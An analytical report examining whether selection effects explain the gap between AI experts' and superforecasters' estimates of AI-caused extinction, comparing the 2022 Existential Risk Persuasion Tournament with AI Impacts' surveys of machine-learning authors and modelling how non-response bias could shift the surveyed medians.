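# What surveys of machine-learning researchers show about selection effects in expert estimates of AI risk

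## The gap between experts and superforecasters, and the selection explanation

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction come mostly from asking people, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Researchers collect probabilities from groups whose judgement might deserve some trust, such as scientists who work on AI or forecasters with a good record on other questions. The results depend partly on who ends up in each group. A selection effect occurs when a sample differs from its population because of how people came to be in it. For example, AI researchers who volunteer for a study of human extinction could easily be more worried about it than colleagues who ignored the invitation.

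In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Some readers attribute the gap to the kind of expert who signs up for such a tournament. Surveys sent to thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI venues help check that explanation, since the median answer to similar questions was about 5%.

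### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate change, and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. The other 89 were superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues had picked for their unusual accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. The questions in those contests covered topics such as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold, with answers due within a year or two.

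Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other, and in the last stage each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

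The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for the long-range questions they also asked participants to predict what the other experts and the superforecasters would say, and rewarded them for coming close. This method is called reciprocal scoring. The headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, which the organisers did not directly reward.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, defines an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. She defines AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing the world population below 5,000. The threshold for extinction is very high, and several teams defended low forecasts by pointing to remote populations that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down. If AI systems took permanent control while billions of people lived on, that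 would meet neither definition.

The table shows medians. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted, so a few extreme answers can't shift it much, though they can shift an average.

| Outcome | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
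| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', a difference of only 2.6 percentage points. For catastrophe, the experts' median is a little under six times the superforecasters', but the difference is nearly ten points.

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed before they had exchanged any arguments. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that at the private first stage, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The experts' median fell by half over the following months, perhaps because of persuasion or the news at the time, but the ratio between the groups hardly shrank. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential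 risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. If four months of discussion did so little, it is natural to look for the source of the disagreement in how the participants already differed when they arrived.

Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.55%, again seven or eight times the superforecasters' figure of 0.074%. On natural causes such as asteroids, experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly, at about 0.004%. Karger takes that agreement as a sign that the experts were not just careless with small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) notes that participants who gave higher numbers for AI also tended to give higher numbers for biological and nuclear risks. This pattern would appear if recruitment had mostly reached people who already feared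 man-made catastrophe, but also if specialists understand dangers in their own field that outsiders miss. The XPT results alone cannot separate the two explanations.

### Why the experts may have been unusual

The organisers recruited experts by contacting academic departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and by advertising on blogs and Twitter, rather than drawing them at random from a list. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, with a third to settle disagreements, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. Karger calls the result a "convenience sample". According to an appendix to the tournament's report, those who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields.

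One of the advertisements is still on the discussion forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock's research team asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The team offered between $2,000 and $10,000 and quoted an endorsement from Will MacAskill, one of the movement's best-known philosophers. An AI researcher who had never thought about extinction would have had little reason to read that page and even less reason to apply.

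The participants' backgrounds are consistent with the selection explanation. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

The meetup figure is weaker evidence about AI experts than it looks, because it covers experts in all fields. If all 80 experts answered the question, about 34 of them had been to a meetup. Only 32 of the 80 were AI specialists, so the 34 could include all of them or none. The true number is surely somewhere in between, and AI may well be the field with the most attenders, but the percentage does not establish that. Attendance at one meetup also does not show that the movement influenced people's views, since people who already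 worry about AI have a reason to go. The most helpful evidence would be the AI forecasts split by attendance. If AI experts with no link to the movement also had a median near 3%, the affiliation would explain little.

Dropout may also have contributed to the selection effect. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader argued that months of seemingly unpaid deliberation about the future are a familiar hobby for superforecasters but an odd thing for an expert to agree to. If so, the experts who took part would be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and perhaps therefore to arguments about extinction. This is conjecture, because nobody tested the participants' personalities.

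Hadshar reports tournament forecasts separately for the people who also answered a survey after the tournament. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 2% among the 21 AI experts in that subset, compared with 3% among all 29, so the eight who skipped the survey must have leaned towards higher estimates. Eight people is thin evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the less worried experts dropped out and left the more worried ones behind. The 3% figure also includes 29 of the 32 AI specialists, so dropout can't have removed many of them from the result.

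The AI experts also varied in how alarmed they were. The five who best predicted other people's forecasts had a median extinction estimate of 0.24%, lower than the median for all superforecasters, so at least three AI experts gave estimates of 0.24% or less. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. We would expect this if most of their acquaintances shared their concern, though there are other reasons people often overestimate how much others agree with them.

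Selection could also have made the measured gap smaller than the real one. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong and the subject wasn't worth their time. If many others declined for the same reason without saying so, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

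### Three places where selection can enter

People who say "selection" explains the gap may mean different processes, and a survey of AI researchers provides evidence about only one of them.

The XPT's AI experts were people working on AI who heard about the tournament, applied, got a place and stayed. If those steps favoured worried researchers, these experts would give higher estimates of AI risk than AI researchers in general.

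Selection into the AI profession happens years before any survey. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has a better reason to make a career of it than someone who expects another disappointment, and people who expect the technology to be very powerful may also expect it to be very dangerous. Selection could also work in the opposite direction if people who find AI frightening or distasteful choose other careers. Either way, the views of the whole field would differ from those of equally clever people outside it, and surveying every author in the field would not remove the difference.

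Selection could also help explain the superforecasters' low estimates. Superforecasters earned the title on short-run questions, where assuming that things will go on roughly as before usually works well. That habit could produce low estimates of an unprecedented event whether or not they are correct. Superforecasters' record does not settle whether they are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

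A survey of AI authors tests for selection into the tournament because it replaces 29 volunteers with a much broader sample from the same profession. It cannot show how choosing to work on AI affected respondents' views, since all of them made that choice, and it contains no information about superforecasters. Karger draws the same contrast in sampling, noting that the surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, start from a defined list of authors, so a reader at least knows which population the respondents came from.

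### What the explanation predicts

Write $T$ for the median of the tournament's AI experts, $S$ for the median of the superforecasters, and $F$ for the median that the whole field of AI researchers would give if all of them answered the same question under the same conditions. Then

$$T - S = (T - F) + (F - S).$$

The term $T - F$ is the part of the gap that comes from selection into the tournament. The term $F - S$ is the remaining gap between the field and the superforecasters, whatever its cause, including the other two kinds of selection and the possibility that one group knows better. The tournament gives $T = 3\%$ and $S = 0.38\%$ but no value for $F$, so $F$ has to come from a survey.

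The weak version of the selection explanation is that the tournament's experts were more worried than is typical in their field. If so, $F$ is below 3%, but AI researchers and superforecasters could still disagree by a large margin.

In the strong version of the selection explanation, selection into the tournament accounts for the entire gap. If so, ordinary AI researchers agree with the superforecasters, the experts in the XPT were exceptions, and $F$ should be near 0.4%.

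If the field's median fell between those of the superforecasters and the tournament experts, selection would explain part of the gap, and the share would depend on the scale. With a field median of 1%, selection would explain 2 of the 2.62 percentage points, or about three quarters of the gap. In ratios, it would explain about half, because the tournament experts' median would be three times the field's, and the field's would be 2.6 times the superforecasters'. A field median above 3% would count against both versions of the selection explanation and suggest that the tournament had attracted AI researchers who were less worried than their colleagues.

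The tournament figure comes from only 29 AI experts, which limits how precisely these predictions can be tested. Even if the experts had been a random draw, the usual 95% interval for the field's median would run from roughly the 10th to the 20th of their answers, ranked from lowest to highest. A survey result slightly below 3% would therefore give little support to the weak version. The strong version is easier to judge, because 0.4% and 3% are far apart.

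The other difficulty is that the 3% figure comes from the end of the tournament, after the experts had argued with superforecasters for months. Someone who fills in a survey alone is more like a tournament expert at the private first stage, when the AI experts' median was 6%. If 6% is the right benchmark, the weak version requires only a field median below 6%, while the strong version requires one near the superforecasters' first-stage figure of 0.5%.

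## How the tournament experts compare with broad samples of AI authors

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they had shown an interest in risk. The answers give a rough value for $F$, the median of the whole field.

### Whom the surveys reached

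The 2016 and 2022 survey invitations went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The 2016 survey drew 352 responses, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who later wrote to the same people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (journal version, October 2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2022 survey drew 738 responses from a random half of the previous year's authors. That was 17% of the people contacted, which implies about 4,300 invitations.

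The 2023 survey was much larger. It added two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), a third machine-learning conference (ICLR) and a journal (JMLR). The team collected about 21,800 names from 2022 publications and found email addresses for 20,066. Of these, 1,607 bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) answered. The 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, which suggests that adding the four venues did little to change the mix of opinion.

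### What the authors answered

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions that mentioned extinction. One was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

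In the other question, respondents directly estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This report calls that wider category an extinction-level outcome. Each respondent received one of three versions at random. The general version specifies no deadline or cause. The loss-of-control version concerns the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version, new in 2023, adds a time limit to the general one.

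| Group and outcome | Deadline | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters: extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – | – | – |
| XPT AI experts: extinction | 2100 | 3% | – | – | – |
| Authors: "extremely bad" effect, assuming HLMI | None | 5% | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Authors: extinction-level outcome, general | None | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
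| Authors: extinction-level outcome, loss of control | None | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Authors: extinction-level outcome, 100 years | 2123 | – | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In the 2023 survey, 2,704 people answered the question about long-run effects, 1,321 answered the general version, and about 660 answered each of the other two. The 2022 figures for the general and loss-of-control versions are much less reliable because only 149 and 162 people, respectively, answered them.

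The general version's mean is more than three times its median because the answers are very lopsided. At least half the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%.

Few respondents gave answers between 5% and 10%. At least half answered 5% or below and 47% answered 10% or above, so no more than about 3% can lie between. Saying that AI researchers think the risk is 5% therefore describes the field poorly, because nearly half the respondents gave at least twice that. The gap also makes the 10% median for loss of control less surprising. In that version, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, which was only four points higher than in the general version but enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

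### The comparison at face value

Ordinary AI authors put the risk at 5%, slightly above the 3% given by the tournament's AI experts and about 13 times the superforecasters' estimate. The difference between 3% and 5% means little, because the 95% interval that Grace and colleagues quote for the tournament experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%, which includes 5%. The superforecasters' interval, from 0.10% to 0.75%, is well below 5%.

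If that were the whole story, both the weak and the strong version of the selection explanation would be in trouble.

The tournament's generalists, who study existential risk for a living, had a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI. The match with the surveys is suspicious, because it would be odd if a broad sample of AI authors, most of whom work on other things, were as worried about extinction as people who chose it as their subject. More likely, the tournament and the surveys were measuring somewhat different things.

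Similar survey wording has also drawn answers well above 5%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the general version. Their median before the event was in the 40–60% range. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the audience was also a different population, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later.

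### Which way each difference pushes

The most important difference between the surveys and the tournament is the outcome they measure. The surveys count permanent machine control over a large surviving population as an extinction-level outcome, while the tournament does not count it as extinction, and this pushes the survey figure up.

The size of this effect is unknown because nobody asked the authors to split their estimate between extinction and other outcomes. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. AI Impacts takes this as some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total.

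Two of the three direct versions have no time limit, which should raise the answers because the risk over all time is at least as large as the risk by 2100, but the effect was small. Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the share of respondents who answered 10% or more only from 47% to 41%. The 100-year limit still ends 23 years after the tournament's deadline. The tournament experts' median rose from 1.1% by 2050 to 3% by 2100, and at that pace it would reach about 3.9% by 2123.

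Respondents to the question about long-run effects must also assume that HLMI will exist. If most of the danger comes from HLMI, this assumption raises their estimates by excluding futures in which nobody ever builds it. An author who answers 5%, gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, and sees no danger without it would put the overall risk at 4%. The assumption can't explain the 5% median in general, however, because the direct versions don't include it and their medians are at least as high.

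The difference in dates between the tournament and the 2023 survey seems to have had little effect on the medians. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, while the 2023 survey followed a year of rapid progress and public warnings that might have made authors more worried. However, the 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, during the tournament, and its medians were the same as those of 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" effects fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys, although authors in 2023 expected HLMI 13 years sooner.

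The typical respondent to the 2023 survey finished the questionnaire in about 16 minutes, while the final tournament forecasts followed months of debate. If debate would have lowered the survey respondents' estimates too, the survey figure is too high to compare with the final forecasts, and the experts' private first-stage forecasts are a fairer benchmark. That comparison is still imperfect, since someone who has signed up for months of forecasting probably thinks harder about a first answer than someone filling in a questionnaire.

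The tournament organisers also picked the applicants with the most expertise, whereas the surveys accepted anyone with a recent paper at one of the selected venues. This difference probably doesn't matter much, because in 2023, 58% of all authors gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" effect, compared with 56% of those whose work had more than 10,000 citations.

### The closest match

The best available comparison is between the 100-year version of the question from 2023 and the first stage of the tournament. Both have a deadline about a century away or less and do not assume that HLMI will arrive, and neither group of respondents had debated with superforecasters. The general version from 2022 is closer in date to the tournament, but it has no deadline and only 149 answers. Its median is also 5%, so using it instead would not change the comparison.

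In this comparison, the median is 5% for the surveyed AI authors, 6% for the tournament experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The biggest remaining difference between the questions is that the survey's covers a wider range of outcomes. This and the survey's extra 23 years both push its figure up, so 5% is better read as an upper bound on $F$ than as an estimate of it.

The gap between $F$ and the ceiling above it depends mostly on what share of the authors' 5% is literal extinction. The table works through four possible shares. Multiplying a median by a fixed share is only an approximation, since authors surely differ in how they would divide their estimates.

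| Share of the authors' 5% that is literal extinction | Implied $F$ | Part of the 5.5-point gap due to selection into the tournament | Tournament experts ÷ field | Field ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 1 point | 1.2 | 10 |
| Half | 2.5% | 3.5 points | 2.4 | 5 |
| A quarter | 1.25% | 4.75 points | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| A tenth | 0.5% | 5.5 points | 12 | 1 |

The strong version of the selection explanation holds only in the bottom row, which assumes that nine tenths of the authors' estimate covers outcomes that leave many people alive. That share seems high, though no survey has ruled it out. The weak version has more support than it did from the raw numbers. If literal extinction makes up half of the authors' estimate, their median for extinction is well under half the tournament experts', and selection accounts for most of the gap in percentage points. Even then, the authors'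 median would be five times the superforecasters'.

The 6% figure comes from only about 30 experts, so the weak version is plausible but not established. Asking authors to estimate the risks of literal extinction and severe disempowerment separately would help more than collecting another few thousand answers to the existing questions.

### A lower figure from 2019

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median for "extremely bad" effects has stayed at 5% since 2016, as Grace and colleagues note. But Zhang and colleagues asked the same question in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

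The researchers contacted all 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 524 responses (20%). They also contacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 84 responded. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about long-run effects. The median respondent gave a 20% probability to an "extremely good" outcome, the same as in 2016, but only 2% to an "extremely bad" one.

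The difference is probably not due to chance. At least half of the 2019 respondents gave 2% or less, while only 42% of the 2023 respondents gave less than 5%. With 373 answers in one survey and 2,704 in the other, a gap of eight points is nearly three standard errors.

The definition of advanced AI may have contributed to the difference. Most of the 2019 respondents read about machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Impacts surveys described machines that outperform everyone at everything, which sound more dangerous. The people from the 2016 survey saw that stricter definition again, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how good or bad they expected the effects to be overall. But the smaller group had at most 84 people, and a three-point change in the probability of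 an extreme outcome could easily fail to show up in an overall score.

A change in opinion is a less plausible explanation. Worry would have had to fall between 2016 and 2019 and then return to exactly its old level by 2022. This is possible, but nothing else in the surveys supports it.

The lower figure makes selection a more plausible explanation. If the field's median is 2%, selection into the tournament accounts for four of the 5.5 percentage points between the tournament experts and the superforecasters at the first stage, before any allowance for the wider outcome. For the strong version to hold, literal extinction would then have to make up a quarter of the authors' estimate instead of a tenth, which is much easier to believe. The AI Impacts figures deserve more weight because they come from three surveys and many more people, but anyone who cites the 5% as settled should also know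 about the 2%.

### Newer surveys

The comparison with the tournament relies on answers from 2023 and earlier because the results of the 2024 author survey have been slow to appear. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. In March 2026, the creator of a Manifold prediction market that depends on the 2024 median, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them.

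A larger survey from University College London might seem to contradict the 5% figure. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024 according to Tech Brew (2025). Some 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, while only 9% thought the risks outnumbered the benefits. The survey also asked what worried them most about AI. The team's own account of the answers, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation), suggests that they are not concerned about this threat.

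These results are compatible with a 5% median. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still think AI will probably do more good than harm and name misinformation as the biggest worry. About 68% of the 2023 authors thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" effect. Some respondents to the 2023 survey also rated 11 possible problems, and the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey is good evidence about what AI researchers are thinking about, but it doesn't give a numerical value for $F$.

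The same applies to a newer survey of AI researchers. Sandle (November 2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could take that position with an extinction estimate of 0.5% or 50%, depending on how much risk they find acceptable and what other harms they think a slowdown might prevent.

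## Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer the surveys

The 5% median describes the 2,778 people who answered the 2023 survey. About 15,700 others had working email addresses but did not answer. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the author surveys have a selection effect of their own, and the value of $F$ estimated from them is too high.

Survey researchers call it unit non-response when an invited person does not take a survey at all, and item non-response when someone takes the survey but skips a question or stops early. Unit non-response is harder to study because the people who didn't take the survey gave no answers.

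If people ignored the email for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, a 15% sample would give much the same median as a 90% sample. But a low response rate leaves a lot of room for error if their reasons were related to those views. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run effect. Without any information about the people who didn't respond, the share among everyone invited could be as low as 9% or as high as 94%.

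### The critics

In the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently from those who responded. Lilly added that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The University College London survey had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons are a fair defence of AI Impacts' effort to get responses, but they don't show that its respondents were representative, because the other surveys could be just as skewed.

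Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* names some of the sceptics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she usually does when strangers email to ask for more work. She suspects that this habit leaves surveys with too many junior people.

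Of the three, only Dietterich clearly chose not to take part because of his opinion about the subject. Van Erven's answers are in the data, and Mitchell's reason has nothing to do with risk. Some researchers also distrust AI Impacts because it has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, and that distrust could keep other sceptics from answering.

### Skipped questions and early exits

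In 2023, almost everyone who took the survey answered the extinction question they were shown. Each respondent saw only one of the three direct versions, and 2,637 people, or 95% of everyone who took the survey, answered it. A common misreading is that three quarters of the sample refused, because only 655 people answered the 100-year version. The question about long-run effects, which respondents could not skip, was answered by 97%.

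About 95% of those who began the survey reached the last question. AI Impacts calculates the worst case, in which the least worried 5% of people left early and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the direct question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

The 2022 survey gives weaker evidence on this point. Only 73% of respondents finished it, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about long-run effects. If everyone who didn't answer had been less worried than everyone who did, the median for all 738 would lie at about the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. That would be between 0% and the recorded median of 5%, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that 25% of respondents answered 0%. But almost everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it, and its median was the same, so early exits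 probably did little to bias the 2022 median.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 would have answered below 5%, adding them would lower the share of answers at 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since many must have left because they were busy or bored.

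### The invitation and the payment

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so someone who had never heard of the survey had little basis for deciding whether to take part based on their views on extinction. However, the emails named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which had drawn a lot of press attention. A researcher who followed AI risk closely could have guessed that the survey would ask about it.

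AI Impacts has some evidence that recognising an organisation in the invitation had little effect on response rates. In 2022 it tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Before further reminders, response rates were 8–9% for every combination of logos. The organisers changed other parts of the emails at the same time and admit that this was not a careful experiment. Similar response rates also do not show that the same kinds of people responded, because a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics.

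The 2016 survey is better evidence because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then and the response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023. Its median for "extremely bad" effects was already 5%. Recognition of AI Impacts may have had more influence on how many of the most worried researchers responded. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" effects at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. That share would rise if worried researchers became more likely to respond, but also if researchers in general became more worried. Either change would raise the mean much more than the median.

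AI Impacts also tested payment. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment gives unconcerned researchers a reason to spend fifteen minutes on the survey, which should reduce any selection by opinion. But it can't eliminate that selection, and $50 means little to someone on an industry salary. Larger payments may not help. Grace reports that offering $100 in 2022 "if anything" lowered the response rate, though lilly found this hard to believe.

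### The people who did not answer

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 survey. The table shows the largest differences between the two samples, along with the views of respondents from the same groups.

| Group | How often they took part | Views of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% for an extinction-level outcome, same as academics |
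| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 59% gave an "extremely bad" effect at least 5%, against 58% of all respondents |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Median of 10% for an extinction-level outcome among those who had studied in Asia, against 5% for North America and Europe |

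Correcting for these differences would hardly change the median. A sample with more women would have fewer extreme answers, but women made up only about a tenth of each sample. Including more researchers from Asia would raise the estimate.

More experienced respondents were somewhat less likely to give an "extremely bad" effect at least a 5% chance. The share who did was 54% among those with five or more years in their field, 51% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with twenty or more. If Mitchell is right that established researchers are less likely to answer, the survey somewhat overstates the field's concern. The overstatement would be modest, since almost half of even the twenty-year group gave at least a 5% chance.

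The comparison covers only public information, such as sex, employer and number of citations. Researchers who match on all of these can still disagree completely about extinction, and the comparison would not show it. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining the survey, but only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them gave reasons connected to their opinions, saying they did not want such research to help the case for slowing AI down or to draw attention away from "systemic problems".

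AI Impacts thinks such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, and probably fewer. If the figure is 10%, all of these people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then 53% of the whole field would answer 5% or more, and the median would stay at 5%. If the true proportion is instead two in twelve, that share falls to just under 50%. Twelve volunteers are far too few to show which proportion is closer to the truth.

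All this evidence comes from the people who ran the survey. They published the anonymised answers, so outsiders can check the medians, but no dataset contains the opinions of people who never replied.

### Researchers who had barely thought about the subject

Respondents reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which was explained in the survey as having a particular interest in the subject. The median probability given to an extinction-level outcome was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 5% both in the full sample and among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little".

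AI Impacts argues that someone who has barely considered a subject is unlikely to take a survey because of strong feelings about it. This is good evidence that alarmed enthusiasts did not create the 5% figure. A simple calculation supports it. Take out the 10.3% with a particular interest, and assume that every one of them gave an "extremely bad" effect at least 5%. The share at 5% or more among the remaining respondents is

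$$\frac{57.8 - 10.3}{100 - 10.3} \approx 53\%.$$

The median is still 5% after this correction. The correction goes too far, because some people in the field have a strong interest in AI risk, and not all of them are worried. For the share to fall to half, about 16% of the sample would have to be worried enthusiasts who did not belong in it.

The low-interest group is less useful for detecting missing sceptics. A researcher who has thought hard about AI risk, finds it overblown and refuses to answer would have belonged to the high-interest group. Missing such people would inflate that group's 9% median but leave the low-interest group's 5% unaffected. Within the low-interest group, unconcerned people may also have skipped the survey more often than those who felt vaguely uneasy.

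It is also unclear how much more worried the high-interest group was. In one table in the paper, 71% of this group gave "extremely bad" effects more than a 10% chance. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of the same people answered above 10%. The 5% median for the low-interest group comes from the direct extinction questions and does not depend on either table.

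### How large the bias would have to be

Taking out enthusiasts does not deal with a milder tilt across the whole sample, in which each worried researcher is just somewhat more likely to reply. To test for that, suppose that a share $s$ of respondents gave at least 5%, and that such people were $k$ times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share in the whole field is then

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)},$$

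which falls below one half when $k$ is greater than $s/(1-s)$. With $s = 0.58$, the threshold is $0.58/0.42$, or about 1.4. In an evenly divided field, response rates of 17.4% among the more worried half and 12.7% among the less worried half would be enough to produce the published result.

The organisers' evidence cannot rule out that more worried researchers were 1.4 times as likely to respond as less worried ones, so the true median could easily be below 5%. That is a small difference. Response rates differed by more than that between academics and industry researchers, and between women and men. The 10% median for the loss-of-control version is even more sensitive to such differences. Only 51.4% of respondents gave 10% or more, so a ratio of 1.06 would bring the median below 10%.

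Selection would have to be much stronger to push the median below 1%. If $q$ is the share of respondents who answered below 1%, the others would have to be $(1-q)/q$ times as likely to respond as that group. The published summaries suggest that $q$ is around a quarter. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave "extremely bad" effects a 0% chance. In 2023, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the middle half of the answers to the general version spanned 19 percentage points. Because people favour round numbers, that probably means a range from 1% to 20%, with up to a quarter of respondents below 1%. The span for the 100-year version was 19.9 points, which suggests a range from 0.1% to 20% and slightly more than a quarter below 1%.

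With $q = 0.25$, the required ratio is 3. The preprint also gives a rough upper limit for $q$ on the question about long-run effects. Since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, at most 36% can have given the worst outcome zero probability. Even with $q = 0.36$, the required ratio is 1.8.

A ratio of 3 is also a stronger assumption than it sounds, because it has to hold for everyone who answered 1% or more as a group, including people who answered only 1% and had little reason to respond out of alarm. If those people were only slightly more likely to respond than those who said zero, the most worried would have to be well over three times as likely.

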